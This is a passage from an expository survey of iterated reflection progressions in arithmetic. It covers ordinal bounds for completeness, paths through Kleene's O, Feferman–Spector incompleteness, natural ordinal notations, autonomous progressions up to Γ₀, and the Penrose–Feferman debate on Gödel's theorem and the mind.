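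Pakhomov and colleagues obtain exact bounds by replacing the Kleene–Brouwer order with a shorter one from a theorem of Chris Ash and Julia Knight. For n ≥ 1, every true Π(2n+1) sentence is provable by uniform reflection along some computable order of type ω^n + 1. An order of type ω + 1 is therefore enough for any true Π3 sentence, while the Kleene–Brouwer order for such a sentence can be as long as ω^ω.

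The shorter order is easy to describe when n = 1. Let φ again be "for every x there is a y such that for every z, θ(x, y, z)". For each x, start with one element and the candidate y = 0. Whenever some z makes θ(x, y, z) false, put a new element in front of the earlier elements for x and move on to the next y. If some y works for every z, the process eventually stops adding elements, so x contributes a finite chain. If no y works, x contributes an infinite descending sequence.

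For example, it is true that for every k, only finitely many pairs of a power of 2 and a power of 3 differ by exactly k. This is a Π3 sentence, because it has the form "for every k there is a bound beyond which no such pair exists". The simplest construction here adds one element for each pair. For k = 1 there are four pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 8 and 9), so k = 1 contributes a starting element and four more. Since every k contributes a finite chain, L has type ω. Adding the top element t gives type ω + 1.

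The extra element is necessary. Pakhomov and colleagues show that some true Π2n sentence is not provable along any computable order of type ω^n or less. When n = 1, each element a of such an order has only finitely many elements before it. The statement "at most k elements come before a" is Σ2. Together with this statement, the ordinary k-th stage of reflection proves everything that the theory at a proves. So the single theory consisting of all the ordinary finite stages and all true Σ2 sentences proves everything provable along these orders. By the argument Feferman used against local reflection, some true Π2 sentence is not provable in this theory.

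Progressions along O need slightly longer ordinals. A program can check whether a notation stands for a successor or a limit, and can find the predecessor of a successor. A computable order need not have such programs. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore replace each element of L with a copy of ω, in which the next element is always easy to find. This shows that notations for ω^(n+1) + 1 are enough for the true Π(2n+1) sentences, so ω² + 1 is enough for the Π3 sentences. They suspect that this bound is also exact but do not prove it.

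Every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at a notation for some ordinal below ω^ω. No smaller bound works, because for each ordinal α below ω^ω, some true sentence is not provable at any notation for α. Pakhomov and colleagues regard any such bound as a negative result, because it means Turing's ranking by depth fails for uniform reflection too.

### Weaker reflection and intuitionistic arithmetic

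These proofs use uniform reflection for all formulas, but a weaker form may be enough. Pakhomov and colleagues expect that proving the true Π(2n+1) sentences requires reflection only for formulas with at most a fixed number of quantifier blocks beyond 2n+1. They leave open whether reflection for Π(2n+1) formulas alone is enough along orders no longer than ω^n + 1. For n = 1, the question is whether iterating Π3 reflection along orders of type ω + 1 proves all true Π3 sentences.

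Completeness also depends on classical logic. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Albert Dragalin announced in 1969 that iterating uniform reflection over Heyting arithmetic proves exactly the sentences provable with the recursive ω-rule, and Frittaion gives a new proof. With intuitionistic logic, everything the recursive ω-rule proves is realizable, which roughly means that a program can supply the information the sentence requires, such as a suitable y for each x in "for every x there is a y". Some classically true sentences are not realizable, so uniform reflection over Heyting arithmetic never proves them, however far one iterates it.

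## Does the path of notations matter, and can a reasoner know which one to follow?

The path matters, even for uniform reflection. A path through Kleene's O contains one notation for every computable ordinal, and each notation on it extends the earlier ones. Iterated uniform reflection proves every true sentence of arithmetic along some paths. Franzén (2003) points out in *Consistency of formal systems* that along others it does not prove even every true Π1 sentence. No algorithm can pick out a path through O, and every path through O is harder to define than the set of arithmetical truths. A reasoner can still reach larger ordinals by first proving that each new notation denotes an ordinal, but the known progressions of this kind stop at fairly small ordinals.

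### One notation, all notations, and one path

Whether Gödel's first theorem applies depends on how many notations one uses:

- **A single notation a.** A program can list the axioms of T(a), and T(a) is sound, so T(a) is incomplete. For example, it does not prove Con(T(a)).
- **All of O.** With uniform reflection, the theories at all notations together prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Gödel's theorem does not apply because no program can list the axioms of a complete sound theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* accordingly notes that the union of all these theories is not a formal theory.
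- **A single path through O.** The theories on the path may or may not prove every true sentence between them.

No program can list a whole path through O. As *Truth and Turing* notes, a program can list the notations below any given notation, but listing a whole path would yield a notation for an ordinal at least as large as every ordinal on the path. This is impossible because the path would also have to contain notations for still larger computable ordinals.

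Feferman found that complete paths exist. One can build such a path by taking the true sentences one at a time, starting with a notation whose theory proves the first, extending it to a notation whose theory proves the second, and so on. Each extension is possible because the completeness proof works from any starting notation. Also adding the ordinal of the n-th member of O at step n ensures that the path passes every computable ordinal. The construction requires knowing which sentences are true and which numbers are notations, so a reasoner can't use it to discover either.

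### Why a Π¹₁ path is always incomplete

A set of numbers is Π¹₁ if it has a definition of the form "for every set X of natural numbers, ...", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. If the definition begins with "there is a set X" instead, the set is Σ¹₁. The programs that define well-orders form a Π¹₁ set, because an order is a well-order if every non-empty set X of its elements has a least element. O is also Π¹₁, and neither set is Σ¹₁. The set of true arithmetical sentences is both Π¹₁ and Σ¹₁, because it is the only set of sentences that satisfies the usual rules for truth.

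Feferman and Clifford Spector proved in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) that for any Π¹₁ path, some true Π1 sentence is not provable at any notation on the path. They allowed theories far stronger than PA, with variables for sets as well as numbers, as long as the theories can express elementary arithmetic. In *Progressions of theories*, a 2003 post to a logic mailing list, Franzén stresses that the result does not depend on the details of how the theories are defined. Replacing uniform reflection with a stronger principle would therefore not remove the incompleteness.

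Kreisel (1972) used the same idea to prove a further result in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π¹₁-paths*. Suppose that for every n, some theory on a Π¹₁ path P proves or refutes the formula A(n). Then a program can compute for which n some theory on P proves A(n).

One proof assumes that a program can list the axioms of T(a) when given a, that the theories grow along the path, and that each theory is consistent and contains basic arithmetic.

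1. Suppose that each A(n) is decidable somewhere on P, but that no single theory on P decides them all.
2. Call a computable linear order L short if there is an n such that, for every a on P whose theory decides A(n), some order-preserving map sends L into the notations below a.
3. Every well-order L is short. Let b be the notation on P for the type of L. T(b) leaves some A(n) undecided, so any theory on P that decides A(n) comes after T(b), and L fits below its notation.
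4. Every short L is a well-order, because it fits inside a well-order.
5. "L is short" is a Σ¹₁ condition. It asserts that maps exist, and it mentions P only in the form "a is not on P, or ...", which is Σ¹₁ because P is Π¹₁. But the set of programs for well-orders is not Σ¹₁, so the supposition in step 1 is false.
6. Therefore some single theory T(b) decides every A(n), and a program can search its proofs until it finds A(n) or its negation.

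Let A(n) be the Π1 sentence "program n never halts". No program solves the halting problem, so the theories on P leave some A(n) undecided. If program n did halt, every theory on P would refute A(n), because the halting computation can be written out as a proof. So program n never halts, and A(n) is a true Π1 sentence that no theory on P proves.

Kreisel also applied this to functions. If someone follows a Π¹₁ path and calculates a function, defined for every number, by proving its values, then some ordinary program computes the same function.

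Π¹₁ paths exist. Some computable linear orders have infinite descending sequences, but none that are both Π¹₁ and Σ¹₁. Certain numbers outside O have an order like this below them, and the members of that order that belong to O form a Π¹₁ path.

### How hard is a complete path to define?

By Feferman and Spector's theorem, no complete path is Π¹₁. Walsh writes that no complete path is Σ¹₁ either. This is correct, but it also holds for incomplete paths. If a path were Σ¹₁, one could define the computable well-orders as those that fit below some notation on the path, and this definition would also be Σ¹₁.

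In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson quotes a comment by François Dorais that a complete path "must be more complicated than O itself". This is true in the sense that O has a Π¹₁ definition and a complete path does not. But someone with access to all of O could compute a complete path, because the construction above needs only O and the set of true sentences, which O determines.

Anyone able to decide membership in O could settle every arithmetical sentence, even without reflection. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro observed that such a person could do this by going through the theories of Feferman's progression. Franzén replied that Feferman's theorem is unnecessary here, since logicians already knew that every Π¹₁ question reduces to a question about O. For instance, one can turn a sentence φ into an order that is a well-order exactly when φ is true, and then ask whether it is a well-order.

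### Natural notations

When people imagine iterating reflection, they usually think of simple names such as ω² + 1 rather than programs that search for counterexamples. The best-known system of simple names covers the ordinals below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below ε₀ other than 0 is a finite sum of powers of ω, with exponents that never increase from left to right. The exponents are smaller than the ordinal, so one can write them in the same way, and repeat this until only zeros remain. A program can compare two ordinals by comparing their exponents from left to right.

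Pakhomov and colleagues note that along natural notations, the number of steps needed to reach a theory does reflect its strength. Walsh describes a measure that Lev Beklemishev developed from earlier work by Ulf Schmerl. The measure starts with EA⁺, a theory with much less induction than PA, and adds consistency statements along a natural system of notations. The Π1 ordinal of a theory is the least upper bound of the stages the theory contains. PA's Π1 ordinal is ε₀, and PA proves the same Π1 sentences as the stages below ε₀ combined. The ordinal of PA + Con(PA) is ε₀·2, because PA's induction axioms allow another ε₀ steps after the new axiom.

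A theorem of Schmerl explains where ε₀ comes from. Roughly, α steps of reflection for Π(n+1) formulas prove the same Πn sentences as ω^α steps of reflection for Πn formulas. So one step for Π2 formulas proves the same Π1 sentences as ω steps for Π1 formulas, and one step for Π3 formulas proves the same Π1 sentences as ω^ω steps for Π1 formulas. PA is equivalent to EA⁺ with reflection for every class Πn, and going through all the classes gives higher and higher towers of ω, whose limit is ε₀. Reflection for Π1 formulas amounts to consistency, so these ordinals also count consistency steps.

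This partly restores Turing's ranking of theorems by depth, but only for theories that suit the chosen notations.

Logicians usually agree on which notations are natural, but they have no accepted definition of "natural". Beklemishev and Pakhomov show that requiring an order to be easy to compute is not enough. Kreisel's trick of hiding the truth of a sentence in an order still works if the search for a counterexample advances so slowly that comparing two numbers takes hardly longer than reading them. They also consider orders that finite automata can recognise, which are too simple for this trick, but conclude that the approach "still does not meet the goals".

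A definition also has to exclude orders that are too weak. Walsh reports Beklemishev's result that for any reasonable theory and any computable ordinal, there is a description of the ordinal along which induction does not prove the theory consistent. Walsh sees no convincing evidence that a precise definition is possible. Without one, nobody can state exactly the conjecture that consistency statements along natural notations eventually prove every true Π1 sentence.

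### The recognition problem

If T(a) proves φ, then knowing that a is in O is at least as hard as knowing φ, because T(a) is sound for every a in O. But relying on T(a) is circular only if the best reason for believing that a is a notation is φ itself. This is true of the numbers in the completeness proofs but not of the usual notation for ε₀, because one can argue that it describes a well-order from how the sums of powers of ω are built up. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA by induction along this order, and Walsh notes that nearly everyone accepts the other principles in the proof as finitary. Someone who doubts PA may also doubt induction up to ε₀, but the reasons for accepting it do not simply repeat the claim that PA is consistent.

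### Proving each notation before using it

In 1960, Kreisel proposed autonomous progressions, in which one may move to T(a) only after proving in an already accepted theory that a is a notation. PA cannot directly express that a is a notation, so the theories need a formula whose provability guarantees that a is in O.

Kreisel applied the idea to two philosophical positions. Finitism accepts only reasoning about finite objects, and Kreisel's progression for it reaches the ordinals below ε₀. Predicativism, as Weaver describes it in *Predicativity Beyond Γ0*, holds that sets must be "built up from below", so a set's definition may not refer to a totality that already includes that set. In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently showed that the progression for predicative analysis, the predicativist theory of sets of natural numbers, reaches exactly the ordinals below Γ₀.

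To define Γ₀, let φ₀(β) be ω^β. The function φ₁ lists the ordinals β for which ω^β = β, starting with ε₀. The function φ₂ lists the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged, and so on. At limit stages, the function lists the ordinals common to all the earlier lists. Γ₀ is the limit of the sequence that begins 1, φ₁(0) = ε₀, φ_ε₀(0), where each term is the index of the function used to define the next. From any term, a predicative reasoner can eventually prove that the next is well-ordered. The reasoner can therefore reach each term in finitely many moves between theories, but cannot reach Γ₀ this way.

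Because each step requires a proof, a program can list every theory that an autonomous progression reaches. These theories all lie within a single formal theory, and Gödel's theorem applies to it. The autonomy condition gives the reasoner grounds for each step but rules out completeness.

Weaver disputes that predicative reasoning stops at Γ₀. The same argument leads from each term to the next in the sequence of ordinals approaching Γ₀. A reasoner who understands that argument and accepts ordinary induction should be able to conclude that all the terms are well-ordered, and hence that Γ₀ is too. Defenders of the limit have to explain why the reasoner can take every step but cannot see that every step is possible. Weaver also argues that the standard systems assume too much. They prove induction for sets along a notation, but inferring that the theory at that notation is sound requires induction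 for a property that may not define a set predicatively.

The theorem about the formal progression is settled, but there is dispute about whether the progression captures what a predicativist should accept. Weaver's objection is strong because it uses only induction over the natural numbers, which predicativists already accept.

### Penrose, Feferman and Franzén on minds and machines

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computation can account for mathematical understanding. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that mathematicians can establish, and that they can know F to be sound. They would then know that F is consistent, but F does not prove Con(F). Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". He holds that we recognise the soundness of systems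 such as PA by understanding what their axioms mean, and that the same understanding takes us beyond each system.

One could reply that a machine can also add Con(F) and repeat the step. Penrose answers that no algorithm fixed in advance can do this for all computable ordinals. In his review *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), Feferman agrees with this answer but corrects much of Penrose's logic. For example, Penrose claims that adding Con(F) to a consistent system F always gives a consistent system. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is a counterexample, because it is consistent, but adding its consistency statement makes Con(PA) provable, contradicting the added axiom. Feferman does not think that such errors defeat the main argument by themselves.

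Feferman also found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and agreed that mathematicians do not find proofs by listing them mechanically. But he denied that Gödel's theorem strengthens the case against such a model. Mathematicians can establish the consistency of F without a general grasp of truth for F, by reducing the question to a system they have better reasons to accept, as proof theorists have done for many systems. When F is a set theory, the claim that we see its axioms to be true of an intended universe of sets relies on a Platonism that few philosophers of mathematics accept.

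Feferman contrasts Penrose with Gödel, who concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are arithmetical problems of a simple form that no humanly conceivable proof can settle. Feferman's *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* gives the opposing thesis that some formal system proves exactly the actual and potential theorems of human mathematics. If this thesis is true and the system is consistent, its consistency statement is a truth that humans can never prove. Penrose's argument excludes such a system only if mathematicians can know that the system is sound.

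The results about paths do not close this gap. They show that no algorithm recognises all the members of O, but not that people can recognise more of them than any machine can. Franzén could not see how the completeness theorems could help in discussing what we know or can know in mathematics. For him, the important point is that if we know a to be a notation, then T(a) formalises part of our potential or implicit mathematical knowledge. Someone who accepts PA and can see that a particular order is a well-order is already in a position to accept all the theorems that reflection yields along it, including any they have never thought of and any that PA alone does not prove. How far this knowledge extends depends on which orders the person can recognise as well-orders.
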